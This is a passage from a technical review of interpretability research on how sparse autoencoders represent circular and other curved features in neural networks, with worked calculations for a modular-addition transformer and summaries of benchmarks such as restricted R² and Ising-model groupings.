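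Engels and colleagues also considered a definition based on computation. For a given set of prompts, a subspace determines the answer if replacing the part of an activation in that subspace with the corresponding part from another prompt always makes the network give the other prompt's answer. The representation is multidimensional if the smallest such subspace has more than one dimension. This definition is closer to describing what the network uses, but it requires the researcher to choose a task in advance. Engels and colleagues wanted to find features without knowing what to look for, so they kept the statistical definition.

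They derive a prediction about SAEs from irreducibility. If a dictionary has just two atoms for a two-dimensional irreducible feature, both must be active on almost every input where the feature is present, because otherwise the feature would be a mixture. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so training will probably produce many atoms spread over the feature's plane if the dictionary is large enough and the feature common enough. The ring calculation supports this, since two atoms with an offset have an average L1 of 2 and a ring of seven has 1.07.

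Engels and colleagues then propose to find circles by grouping atoms that point in similar directions. How well this works depends on how finely the atoms tile the circle. Neighbouring atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.87 in a ring of twelve and 0.62 in a ring of seven. In a ring of four, they are perpendicular and look unrelated. Bhalla and colleagues object more generally that atoms that share a curved structure need not point in similar directions, and that being active together is a better sign that atoms belong to the same structure.

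### Capture, shattering and dilution

Spreading atoms around a ring is one way to represent a circle. Bhalla and colleagues contrast it with capture, in which a small fixed group of atoms rebuilds every point. Formally, an SAE captures a curved structure M with precision ε if there is one set S* of at most k atoms such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every x in M,

where the sum runs only over the atoms in S*. The number k is the dimension of the flat space that contains M. It is 2 for a circle, although one angle is enough to specify a point on it. The two-atom solution with an offset is an example of capture.

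Their subspace-recovery theorem gives conditions under which this happens. It requires that exactly k atoms of the dictionary span the structure's flat space and that the SAE's reconstruction error on the structure is at most λ. It also limits the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms in the dictionary:

μ < 1/(2k − 1).

If these conditions hold, an idealised encoder captures the structure with an error proportional to λ. For a circle, the coherence must be below 1/3, so the lines through any two atoms must be at least 70.5 degrees apart.

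This condition excludes every ring of three or more atoms, because a plane has room for only two lines that far apart. The theorem shows that capture follows if the dictionary contains two suitable atoms and no others in the plane, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce such a dictionary. The ring calculation suggests that training won't, at least with an L1 penalty.

The proof in Bhalla and colleagues' appendix also lets each coefficient be any real number, although they define an SAE as having ReLU codes, which cannot be negative. The proof centres the structure at the origin by absorbing the shift into the SAE's offset. It replaces the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the atom that best matches the remaining error and then refits all the coefficients. With two perpendicular atoms, the coefficients for a centred circle are cos θ and sin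 θ, and each is negative for half of the circle. A ReLU code could imitate them by adding the two opposite atoms, but opposite atoms have an absolute cosine similarity of 1, which violates the coherence condition.

So for a circle centred on the origin, the theorem describes a dictionary with signed coefficients, which is not what a standard SAE has. Capture with non-negative codes is possible if the circle lies far enough from the origin. For example, the activation might contain a fixed vector whenever a weekday is mentioned, plus a point on a circle for the particular day. Take three mutually perpendicular atoms and a circle of radius r, in a plane at right angles to the direction midway between them. If the centre of the circle is at a distance h from the origin, then each coefficient has the form

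h/√3 + r√(2/3) cos(θ − θᵢ),

where the three angles θᵢ are 120 degrees apart. None of the coefficients becomes negative as long as r is at most h/√2, or about 0.71 of the centre's distance from the origin. The same three atoms then rebuild every point, and each coefficient rises and falls once around the circle. This fits the definition of capture if one counts the direction of the centre as a third dimension.

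An L1 penalty would still favour tiling. The three coefficients always add up to √3 · h, or 1.73h, whereas a tiling atom, which points at a place on the circle, would need a coefficient of only √(h² + r²), which is 1.22h for the largest circle the three atoms can hold. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so it can leave all three atoms active if k is large enough. In tests on artificial data, Bhalla and colleagues found that TopK SAEs capture curved structures best at intermediate values of k.

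When capture fails, tiling can take two forms, shattering and dilution. In shattering, each atom covers its own short stretch of the curve and is usually inactive when the others are active, so the sets of atoms active at different places hardly overlap. In dilution, several redundant atoms are active at every point and the active sets overlap heavily, but no group of k atoms accounts for the whole curve. Both forms can reconstruct the activations accurately.

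Bhalla and colleagues distinguish these regimes using only the codes. They record only whether each atom is on or off and fit an Ising model, which assigns each pair of atoms a coupling. The coupling is positive if one atom's activity makes the other's more likely, given the state of all the remaining atoms, and negative if it makes it less likely. They then average the signs of the couplings within a group. An average near +1 in a group of about k atoms indicates capture. In a group much larger than k, an average near −1 indicates shattering, and an average near zero indicates dilution.

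The ring of twelve atoms, with two neighbours active at a time, is closer to shattering. Only 12 of its 66 pairs are ever active together. Counting those pairs as +1 and the others as −1 gives an average of −0.64, although fitted couplings could differ because they take the other atoms into account. Widening each atom's range would make more pairs overlap and move the average towards zero.

Bhalla and colleagues regard dilution as the real problem for interpretability. In capture, the atoms in a group are active together, and in shattering, they are mutually exclusive, so one can identify the group from a clear pattern in both cases. Dilution leaves no such pattern, even though the code still contains the geometry.

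### Recovery and extreme sparsity

The difficulties may not be specific to circles. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs also fail to recover ordinary one-dimensional features unless these are extremely sparse.

They assume that each true feature is zero with probability S and positive otherwise, independently of the others, and that the network stores the features in superposition. Their SAE has no offset and no sparsity penalty, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder. They prove that as S approaches 1, so that almost no input has two active features, an optimal SAE recovers the true features. If the dictionary has exactly as many atoms as there are features, this solution is unique apart from the order of the atoms. At lower levels of sparsity, recovered features can shrink or vanish.

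One of their examples uses three feature directions at 120 degrees in a plane, the same arrangement as the smallest ring. The true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Some of this loss occurs before the activation reaches the SAE. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged. Strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 therefore reconstruct the activation exactly, even though they aren't the strengths that produced it, and no encoder could distinguish the two sets.

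In an experiment with artificial features in 20 dimensions and an SAE with 200 atoms, Cui and colleagues found that each atom responded to fewer true features as the features became sparser. As a remedy, they propose giving more weight in the reconstruction error to activation dimensions that seem to carry fewer features. This raised the average score for automatically written feature labels by 3.8 percentage points on the language model Pythia-160M.

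These theorems do not apply directly to a circle, because its cosine and sine are neither independent nor always positive. A circle is far from the favourable case in the theorems, since its two coordinates are usually active together. The uniqueness result has no counterpart for a circle, because every rotation of the circle is an equally good solution. The proposed remedy of weighting the dimensions differently would not change this much, since it can stretch the circle into an ellipse but cannot turn it into separate lines.

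### The geometry built into each design

A different SAE design might suit circles better, since the flat boundaries of ReLU and the wedges of TopK favour concepts of different shapes. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trace this difference to the encoder's non-linear step, which they treat as a projection that moves a list of numbers to the nearest permitted code. For ReLU, the permitted codes are those with no negative entries. Training can only find dictionaries that work with the codes the encoder can produce.

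One test of this used clusters of points in two dimensions, with each cluster standing for a concept. A straight line could separate the clusters far from the origin from the rest, but not those closer in. An atom's F1 score measures how well its activity picks out one cluster, and a perfect score is 1. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms scored 1 on an outer cluster but no more than about 0.5 on an inner one. In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension, whereas the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adjusted the number of active atoms to the cluster.

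A straight line can cut off any arc of a circle, so flat boundaries work for a circle on its own. But if other activations also lie beyond that line, an atom for "Tuesday" would respond to them too.

Hindupur and colleagues propose SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) as a remedy. Each atom has a prototype, a learned point in activation space, and the encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to every prototype. It multiplies these distances by a negative constant and projects the result onto the set of codes with non-negative entries that sum to 1. Atoms whose prototypes are far from the activation usually get a coefficient of exactly zero. The number of active atoms can vary between inputs, and the region where an atom is active can be closed on all sides. In the two-dimensional test, SpaDE had atoms with a perfect score for both kinds of cluster.

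SpaDE still tiles a circle, though. Because its coefficients add up to 1, its reconstructions lie on or inside the polygon that joins its atoms. Twelve atoms spaced evenly on the circle would reconstruct every point on it with an error of at most 3.4% of the radius, but each atom would still represent one place on the circle rather than the whole circle. The design helps separate concepts but does not identify the plane in which a network rotates.

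It also fits poorly with activations that are sums of several features. Hindupur and colleagues note that they concentrated on mutually exclusive concepts. Bhalla and colleagues consider activations that are sums of points from two curves in perpendicular spaces. They prove that prototypes that closely cover the sums cannot also lie close to either curve, provided the other curve stays away from the origin. Each prototype represents a particular combination of positions on the two curves, so the dictionary does not separate the curves. On activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, while the standard designs that Bhalla and colleagues trained explained at least 84%.

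## What a dictionary would return for addition modulo 113

The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 places each number on several circles at once. An idealised version of its embedding keeps only the five frequencies the network uses (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gives each one a circle of radius 1 in its own plane. Each number is then a point in ten dimensions, with a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and its activation has length √5, or about 2.24. The prediction below is for this idealised network and is derived from the definitions, not taken from a published source.

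### Three exact dictionaries

At least three dictionaries reconstruct all 113 activations without error:

| Dictionary | Atoms | L0 | Average L1 | Example of an atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-axes: two opposite atoms for every cosine and sine | 20 | 10 | 6.4 | The cosine at frequency 14 is positive |
| One atom for each number on each circle | 565 | 5 | 5 | The place of 17 on the frequency-14 circle |
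| One atom for each number | 113 | 1 | 2.2 | a is 17 |

The half-axes come closest to the network's own method, since they hold the cosines and sines that it multiplies. They also have the highest L0 and L1. (Their L0 is 10 for every number except 0, whose sines are all zero.)

The dictionary with one atom for each number gives the lowest L0 and L1 penalties possible for a dictionary of any size. The code for a non-zero activation must have an L0 of at least 1. For L1, the coefficients are the lengths of steps that lead from the origin to the activation, a distance of √5, so they must add up to at least √5. They add up to exactly √5 only if every active atom points in the direction of the activation. The 113 activations all point in different directions, so reaching this minimum for all of them requires a separate atom for each.

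This remains true when the L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients. The penalty on a reconstruction x̂ is at least λ‖x̂‖, and the best reconstruction of any given length lies on the line from the origin to the activation. A single atom can produce that reconstruction at the minimum penalty. An offset doesn't help either, because the activations are symmetric around the origin.

In the 565-atom dictionary, the five atoms for 17 are always active together. One atom in their combined direction can replace them, which lowers the L1 from 5 to √5. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* uses toy models with two hidden dimensions to study the concern that a sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to learn frequent combinations of features instead of the individual features. In modular addition, the five positions of a number always occur together, so the incentive to combine them is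 as strong as it can be.

A trained SAE also needs an encoder that can produce these codes, and one ReLU per atom is enough. Let the encoder's weights for atom a be the activation of a itself. On input b, the weighted sum is

cos(w₁(a − b)) + cos(w₂(a − b)) + … + cos(w₅(a − b)),

where w₁ to w₅ are the angles per step at the five frequencies. The sum is 5 if a and b are the same number. It is smaller for any other pair, because two different numbers never agree on all five angles, and the largest value it reaches is 2.59, for numbers 16 apart. Subtracting 3, applying the ReLU and multiplying by √5/2 therefore gives √5 for the matching atom and zero for the rest. The weighted sum has the same form as the score the network gives to candidate answers, so the frequencies that separate the right answer from its rivals also separate the atoms.

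The prediction is weaker for a TopK SAE. With k = 1, it can reconstruct the activations exactly only by giving each number its own atom. With k = 10, the half-axes and the number atoms both reconstruct them exactly, and the loss does not favour either. In any design, training may also stop short of the best solution.

### Narrower dictionaries and less regular embeddings

If the SAE has fewer than 113 atoms and may use only one per input, some numbers must share an atom. Sharing causes the least error for numbers 16 apart, such as 17 and 33, whose activations have a cosine similarity of 0.52. An atom halfway between the two activations leaves 24% of their squared length unexplained. A person inspecting this atom would see two numbers with no obvious connection.

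A dictionary could instead give each circle its own ring of seven atoms, for 35 in total. Reconstruction is exact with ten atoms active, at an average L1 of about 5.4, while using only five leaves 6.5% of the variance unexplained. A small λ favours the rings, because they are more accurate, and a large λ favours the shared atoms. On the frequency-14 circle, each ring atom would respond to a run of numbers 8 apart, such as 0, 8, 16 and 24, and a reader might notice the period. A dictionary with too few atoms to give each number its own could therefore reveal more about the frequencies than a wider one.

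Circles of different sizes don't change the best dictionary, but they make some of its atoms harder to tell apart. Suppose the frequency-14 circle has radius 1 and the other four have radius 0.1. The L1 penalty is still lower with one atom per number (1.02) than with one atom per number per circle (1.4). But numbers 8 apart now have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so an atom that two of them share leaves only 1.8% unexplained. A dictionary with about half as many atoms as numbers would then lose very little accuracy.

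Trained embeddings don't consist purely of five circles. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that, in networks trained on addition modulo 97, five frequencies hold 98.5% of the energy (the total squared size) of the transformer's embedding, but only about 75% in two MLPs. One of the transformer's five is frequency 0, a constant that all numbers share and that an SAE's offset could absorb.

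The argument for one atom per number requires only a limited set of activations in different directions and an encoder that can distinguish them. It does not depend on the circles, so the 25% outside the main frequencies would not affect it. As with the clock face, the codes would be the same if the activations had random directions and equal lengths.

Yudin's *Inside the grokked manifold of mod-97 division* studies a network that computes a divided by b modulo 97. The network's embedding stays close to its random starting values, while circles form in the MLP, in the residual stream at the final position and in the weights that produce the scores. An idealised SAE would describe both the embedding and the final residual stream with one atom per number, although only the second contains circles. Yudin is an independent researcher, and most of the figures come from a single training run, with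 checks on four more.

### From the input atoms to the answer

Atoms for the input numbers, such as "a is 17", have counterparts at the output. Just before producing its scores, the network represents a + b on the same five circles. If the distance from the centre doesn't depend on a − b, the activations there are again 113 points, and the sparsest dictionary has 113 atoms of the form "the answer is c".

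A description of the computation has to list which input atoms lead to which answer atom. For example, when "a is 50" and "b is 80" are active, "the answer is 17" becomes active. The 12,769 rules, one for each pair of inputs, make up the addition table modulo 113. Anyone who knows what the network was trained to do could write this table without looking inside the network.

The table also leaves out why the network generalises. The network saw about 3,800 of the pairs in training, and it gets the others right because the same rotation applies to every pair. No row of the table can be worked out from the other rows. With half-axes, the same computation takes 80 products, 16 for each circle, and these work for all pairs.

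Connections between single atoms reveal even less. If a is 50, each answer occurs exactly once as b runs from 0 to 112. Knowing a alone therefore gives no information about the answer, and a diagram of the average influence of each input atom on each answer atom would show equally strong lines everywhere. The rule appears only when we look at pairs of input atoms.

Intervening on the atoms may not reveal the problem. In one test, Yudin replaced the final activation with the average activation for another answer, which is what swapping one answer atom for another would do. The network then gave the new answer every time. He also rotated the activation along its circles by the angle for a chosen shift, and the answer moved by the right amount in 96.7% of cases. Adding a scaled straight-line difference between two answers worked only about half the time, and it became much less reliable for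 shifts of more than four or five places. Swapping answers confirms that the network uses the atoms, but unlike the rotation test, it would work just as well if the answers lay in random directions.

### What the decoder still contains

The code for 17 is a single coefficient, and it contains nothing about circles. The circles survive in the decoder, in the directions of the atoms. The cosine similarity between atoms a and b is

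(1/5) × [cos(w₁(a − b)) + cos(w₂(a − b)) + … + cos(w₅(a − b))],

which depends only on the difference a − b. If we list the atoms in numerical order and compare all pairs, every row of the resulting matrix is the same pattern, shifted by one place from the row above. The pattern is an average of five waves. A Fourier transform of any row therefore has equal peaks at 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and at their mirror images, and is zero everywhere else.

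The order of the atoms is essential here, because the typical size of their similarities is about 0.3, about the same as for 113 random directions in ten dimensions. An SAE returns its atoms in an arbitrary order, so one has to label them before sorting them. The labels are easy to find here, since each atom responds to one number. Numerical order would fail in Yudin's network, where the answers go round the circle in the order of their discrete logarithms, the powers to which one must raise a fixed number to reach them modulo 97. This order turns division into subtraction, but someone who didn't know the task might not think of it.

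The rank and eigenvalues of the similarity matrix don't depend on the order of the atoms. The rank is 10, so the 113 atoms lie in a ten-dimensional space, but 113 random vectors in such a space would give the same rank. If the circles differ in size, the non-zero eigenvalues (the strengths of the matrix's independent components) come in equal pairs, one pair per circle, and each pair suggests a plane. When the circles are all the same size, all ten eigenvalues are equal, so they don't show how to divide the space into five planes.

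Engels and colleagues find circles by grouping similar atoms, which could even mislead here. The two atoms most similar to any number's atom are those for the numbers 16 steps away on either side. Linking each atom to these two gives one ring through all 113 numbers, in the order 0, 16, 32, 48 and so on. This is the order of the numbers on a circle of frequency 7, which the network doesn't use. The ring appears because 14, 35 and 42 are small multiples of 7, so neighbours at frequency 7 are also close together on those three circles. The Ising method of Bhalla and colleagues wouldn't separate the circles either. It would correctly report a large group of mutually exclusive atoms, but would report the same for 113 random directions.

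The Fourier transform works better, but the SAE contributes little to the result. Each atom is the activation of one number, rescaled to length 1, so the decoder is a copy of the embedding. Nanda and colleagues applied the same transform directly to the embedding.

### Whether the placement of atoms is part of the explanation

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Jake Mendel, Apollo Research, 2024) proposes a test for explanations of activation spaces, as part of a general argument about cases like this one. If I understand a space, I should be able to describe it to you in concepts we both understand, and you should be able to build, from that description alone, a space that works equally well.

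An explanation based on an SAE would list the features in words and describe each activation as a weighted sum of the features present. It would allow the features to be placed along any set of nearly perpendicular directions, perhaps with some correlations specified. The essay argues that this explanation fails even if the SAE reconstructs everything perfectly and every feature has a precise label. You could follow it and still put the features in the wrong places, which would make your copy harder for a network to use.

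For the idealised network with p = 113, a dictionary would return 113 features, from "a is 0" to "a is 112", with one active at a time. Someone who rebuilt the representation from this list, giving each feature a random direction, would reproduce every code. But the network's later layers use cosines and sines at particular frequencies, so they could not add with the rebuilt representation.

The decoder specifies all the directions, but Apollo Research's essay rejects it as a way to avoid the problem because nobody understands what the "giant inscrutable decoder matrix" contains. The network's weight matrices would also let you reproduce the activations, but nobody would accept them as an explanation.

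A defender of SAEs can reply that people can go beyond the raw matrix and analyse groups of atoms, which may produce a description short enough to understand. Here, "the similarity of two atoms is the average of five cosines of a − b" replaces more than a thousand decoder entries. Someone given this sentence and the list of numbers could build a working copy of the embedding, up to a rotation that the later layers would have to match.

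This reply seems right for modular addition, but anyone who makes it concedes the essay's main point. The sentence about cosines is added to the list of features, and sparsity plays no part in finding it. The analysis also succeeds partly because we already know the answer. Apollo Research's essay suggests that the search for such structure may suffer from a streetlight effect, because circles are easy to see in two dimensions and researchers were looking for them, having already known about modular addition. Other arrangements may matter just as much and be much harder to recognise.

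The essay also cites as evidence the rich patterns that appear when researchers flatten an SAE's atoms into a two-dimensional map. If the labels explained everything, what remained should look random. The frequency-7 ring is a reason to be careful with this evidence, because a map that keeps close atoms together could show a clear shape that doesn't match any single circle in the network. The shape would still be evidence that the atoms aren't placed at random.

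The essay leaves open how to explain the arrangements. Each might need its own explanation, or a general theory might describe how networks place features, or a new theory might replace superposition and explain the success of SAEs as a side effect. The essay recommends training SAEs on networks that researchers have already reverse-engineered, where they can check whether the SAE leads to the known answer.

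### The MLP

A reader of the essay asked what an SAE could find in the MLP of a Pizza network, where each neuron supplies one rectangle of an integral that doubles the angle. According to the reader, the frequencies, the order of the neurons and two overall scales determine nearly all the geometry of the activations, apart from small differences in where the rectangles fall.

The form of a single neuron suggests an answer. Its input before the ReLU is the familiar sum of two waves, one for each number, and *Assign and Add* (2026) adds a recent example. In a transformer trained on a task that includes modular addition, the inputs to one neuron across all pairs almost exactly match a theoretical wave pattern of frequency 11. With equal phases, the neuron's output is

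ReLU(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)) = ReLU(2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)).

The right-hand side contains a − b as well as a + b, so two pairs with the same sum can produce very different outputs. On the 12-hour clock, a neuron of frequency 1 with φ = 0 outputs 1.73 for the pair (1, 1) but 0 for the pair (4, 10), although both pairs add up to 2.

Answer atoms alone therefore cannot reconstruct this layer. If the angles are spread evenly, the answer a + b accounts for 11% of the neuron's variance over all pairs. The separate contributions of a and b account for 38% each, the difference a − b accounts for 11%, and less than 1% remains. These proportions are the same if the two numbers have different phases, as in a network that keeps the two points separate.

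So an SAE here is trained mostly to reconstruct information about the two inputs. The ten directions that determine the scores carry almost only information about a + b, but the SAE's loss gives them no special weight.

With enough atoms, a dictionary would again minimize L1 by giving each distinct activation its own atom. When the phases are equal, swapping a and b doesn't change the activation, so there are 6,441 distinct pairs. The atoms would have labels such as "50 and 80", and the dictionary would again be the addition table, stored in a single layer. An SAE might not reach this solution. The activations have different lengths, so an encoder with one ReLU per atom may not be able to isolate every pair. A dictionary eight times as wide as the 512-neuron layer would also have only 4,096 atoms, too few for all the pairs.

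A narrower dictionary would have to combine several pairs in one atom, and the split of the variance suggests that many of its atoms would respond to groups of values of a or b. Its atoms could also stay close to the original neurons, but each idealised neuron is active for about half of all pairs, which is far from sparse. No atom corresponds to the integral in any of these cases. The integral appears only in the weights, when one compares the phases of all the neurons that share a frequency.

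### Methods without a sparsity penalty

The sparsity penalty gave the half-axes the highest loss of the three dictionaries, so a method without this penalty might find the frequencies more easily. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested such a method on five transformers trained on addition modulo 113. The method uses no more directions than the layer has dimensions, and its coordinates can be negative.

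The method begins with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. It drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the others to equal variance. It then measures how strongly each direction affects the next layer, rotates the axes to line up with the strongest effects, and drops directions that have no effect. The aim is to keep what the network uses and to make the connections between layers as sparse as possible.

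Bushnaq and colleagues compared the resulting directions with those from PCA alone. They took the ten most important directions in each of three layers and counted how many had at least 90% of their variance explained by a single Fourier term. The new method found 13 to 18 such directions out of 30 in each of the five networks. PCA did about equally well in four networks, finding 13 to 18, but found only 5 in the fifth. The researchers had not expected every direction to have a single frequency, since directions near the output can mix frequencies without harming the computation.

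The new method's advantage over PCA was clearer in leaving out directions that don't affect the output. In the middle layer, about 14 of the PCA directions across the five networks seemed to have no effect on the output, compared with 3 for the new method. In the last layer, PCA kept many irrelevant directions, while the new method kept none. The new method also needed fewer connections than PCA to preserve 99.9% accuracy across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP it needed fewer in only three.

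They then looked for separate circuits by dividing the directions into groups with strong internal connections. Ideally, each group would contain one frequency. This mostly worked in one network, but they chose that network because it was the simplest, and they adjusted a setting of the grouping method for it. The groups in the other networks were less clear.

These results suggest that finding the frequencies doesn't require a sophisticated method, since PCA often finds them. PCA can separate two circles if they differ in size, because each then has its own pair of equal variances. It could not separate the five equal circles of the idealised network. The researchers also had to know what to look for, because they labelled each direction by applying a Fourier transform to its values over all pairs of inputs. On language models, the new method's directions were no easier to interpret than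 PCA's, and Bushnaq and colleagues judged SAE features more interpretable.

*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) uses the neural tangent kernel instead of sparse codes. This kernel is a matrix that records how similarly a network's outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The paper compares the main directions of this matrix with the known Fourier features in an MLP that uses all frequencies and in a transformer that uses only a few.

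### SAEs trained on modular addition

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) did train SAEs on a small MLP that learns addition modulo 53, but they did so to measure how many features the network represents at each stage of training. The MLP has 12-dimensional embeddings and 48 hidden neurons.

Bereska and colleagues calculate each atom's share of the total activity and take the exponential of the entropy of these shares, which gives an effective number of features. If n atoms have equal shares, the number is n, and it is lower if a few atoms dominate. The number fell sharply when the network began to generalise. They interpret the fall as a change from a memorised table to a compact representation of the rule.

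The count alone does not support that interpretation. In the idealised embedding for p = 113, the effective number would be 20 for the half-axes, 113 for one atom per number and 565 for one atom per number per circle. A low number is therefore compatible with a compact rule, but a fall could also mean that the SAE has replaced atoms for pairs with atoms for single numbers. We would need to know which inputs activate each atom to distinguish these cases, and Bereska and colleagues report only the count.

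No published study appears to have trained an SAE on a transformer for p = 113 and described its atoms, so the prediction of one atom per number remains untested.

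## Experiments on artificial data with known circles

Researchers can test dictionaries on circular representations without training a network to produce them. They generate artificial activations by picking random points on a circle, so they know which plane the circle lies in and can compare that plane with the atoms an SAE learns.

### One circle, then two

Engels and colleagues started with points spread evenly around one circle of radius 1. An SAE with two atoms needed its offset to rebuild the circle. With ten atoms, the offset stayed close to zero and the atoms spread out around the circle, with only some of them active for each point. Engels and colleagues conclude that an SAE has no natural choice of directions for a circle.

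Engels and colleagues then put two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was a point on one circle or the other, with equal probability, and the SAE had 64 atoms. Every atom that remained in use lay almost exactly in one of the two planes. To see whether they could find the planes from the dictionary alone, they measured the angle between every pair of atoms and used a clustering algorithm to divide the atoms into two groups based on those angles. The groups matched the planes exactly. For each group, they set the coefficients of all other atoms to zero and rebuilt the activations that used at least one atom in the group. This recovered the two circles almost perfectly.

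Clustering by angle can work, but this was an easy test. The planes were perpendicular, the two circles never appeared in the same activation, and the researchers told the algorithm how many groups to find. If both circles were always present, at independent angles, a single atom combining a position on each circle would need a coefficient of √2 (about 1.41), while two separate atoms would need coefficients that add up to 2. An L1 penalty would then favour the combined atoms, given enough of them to cover the pairs of positions, and clustering by angle would no longer separate the planes.

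### Forty-eight shapes in 128 dimensions

Bhalla and colleagues built a harder test, in which several shapes are present at once. They used eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. There are six versions of each, making 48 shapes, and each lies in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial activation is the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise.

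Bhalla and colleagues generated 2 million of these activations and trained TopK SAEs on them. They gave each SAE 512 atoms and tried nine values of k, the number of atoms active at a time, from 3 to 25. The SAEs received only the sums. For another million activations, the researchers also recorded each shape's contribution so they could score the shapes separately.

The six circles start with radii between 0.5 and 3. Bhalla and colleagues then centre every shape on the origin and rescale it to the same typical size, so that large shapes don't dominate the reconstruction error. This turns the six circles into identical circles in six different planes. The same happens to the spheres, disks and segments, so the 48 shapes in the benchmark are not all distinct.

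In the benchmark, a segment needs one dimension, a circle or disk two, a torus four, and each of the other shapes three. All 48 shapes together need 126 dimensions, just under the 128 available. Bhalla and colleagues define superposition as beginning when this total exceeds the size of the space. By this definition the benchmark has no superposition, although its randomly oriented subspaces do overlap.

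### Restricted R²

The usual scores don't show whether an SAE has captured a circle. A dictionary of four atoms spaced 90° apart in the circle's plane reconstructs the circle perfectly with an L0 of 2. So does a ring of twelve atoms in which the two nearest to each point are active, and its average L1 is lower. The difference that matters here appears only if we keep a few atoms and delete the rest. Four atoms explain all of the circle's variance in the first dictionary but at most 44% in the ring.

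Bhalla and colleagues turn this idea into a score called restricted R². For a given shape, they take all the activations in which it is present and choose n atoms one at a time, each time picking the atom whose direction accounts for most of what is left of the shape's known contribution. They then erase every other coefficient from the SAE's codes and rebuild the contribution from the n atoms alone. The score is

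R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²,

where m is the shape's true contribution to an activation, m̂ is the partial reconstruction, m̄ is the average contribution, and the sums run over the activations. A score near 1 when n equals the number of dimensions the shape needs indicates capture. Bhalla and colleagues vary n from two below this number to two above it, with a minimum of one.

A circle cannot get a score near 1 with n = 2. These SAEs have no offset, and the k largest of their 512 coefficients will normally be positive. Two atoms then explain less than 75% of the variance of a centred circle, whatever their directions. Three atoms can be enough, and the researchers' range for n includes 3 and 4.

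The procedure for choosing atoms could miss some compact solutions, though. After each choice, it removes everything along the chosen atom's line in both directions, although the atom can contribute in only one. With four atoms at right angles, it would pick one atom from each axis, leaving nothing to reconstruct with the opposite atoms. The score could stay at 50% even though the four atoms together reconstruct the circle.

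### From shattering to dilution

Bhalla and colleagues report that restricted R² is highest near k = 4 and falls at lower and higher k. The evidence for the decline at higher k is stronger, because they trained seven SAEs with k between 6 and 25, whereas the decline at lower k is based on a single setting, k = 3.

Two other measures describe how the atoms change. Support size counts the atoms that are active on at least 10% of a shape's points, ignoring very weak activity. Receptive field spread is the typical distance between the points that activate an atom, divided by the typical distance between any two points of the shape. On a circle, an atom that covers a tenth of the circumference has a spread of 0.16, an atom that covers half has 0.73, and an atom that is active everywhere has 1.

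Averaged over all the shapes, these measures show shattering at low k, capture at intermediate k and dilution at high k. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article from Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, places dilution between shattering and capture because it orders the regimes by how many atoms different points on a shape share, rather than by k.

The peak at k = 4 is hard to reconcile with capture in the strict sense. Every activation contains four shapes, so each shape gets one active atom on average, and one atom can reconstruct only one direction of a circle. Four average shapes span between ten and eleven dimensions, so exact reconstruction takes about that many active atoms. Restricted R² can still be fairly high at k = 4. If an SAE gives a circle only four atoms and activates the nearest one, those four explain 82% of the variance by tiling the circle coarsely.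 A high restricted R² therefore shows that a small group of atoms accounts for the shape, but not whether those atoms are active together or one at a time.

### Finding the groups from on/off codes

To find out which atoms work together, Bhalla and colleagues fit their Ising model to the codes. Physicists developed this model to describe magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way or opposite ways. Here, each dictionary atom i has a state sᵢ, which is +1 if the atom is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of states a probability proportional to

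exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the left-hand sum runs over all pairs of atoms. The number hᵢ reflects how often atom i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ is the coupling between atoms i and j. According to the formula, if atom j switches on and nothing else changes, the odds that atom i is on are multiplied by exp(4Jᵢⱼ). A coupling of 0.5 makes the odds about seven times higher, and a coupling of −0.5 makes them about seven times lower.

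Counting how often two atoms are active together would be easier to compute but harder to interpret. An atom that is active on almost every input would seem related to every other atom. Two atoms could also be active together only because each is often active with a third. In the Ising model, hᵢ accounts for each atom's overall tendency to be active, and a coupling of zero means that two atoms are independent given all the others.

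Tiling makes couplings negative because a point on one atom's stretch of the circle does not lie on a distant atom's stretch. In capture, every point of the shape activates the whole group, and the whole group is off when the shape is absent, so the couplings are positive. This requires the shape to be absent some of the time, because atoms that were always on would provide no changes from which to estimate a coupling. In the benchmark, each shape is present in one activation out of twelve.

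A centred circle again does not fit the ideal pattern for capture. In the dictionary of four atoms at right angles, opposite atoms are never active together, so two of the six pairs are negative. If the other four are positive, the average sign is +0.33 instead of +1.

Computing the probabilities exactly would require a sum over all 2⁵¹² possible patterns. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this by choosing the couplings that best predict each atom's state from the states of the others, with a penalty that limits how much the model fits chance patterns. They then ignore the signs of the couplings and run a standard algorithm that finds communities, which are sets of atoms linked more strongly to each other than to the rest. Ignoring the signs lets the same procedure find both captured and shattered shapes. Finally, they check whether the codes within a group vary mainly along a few directions.

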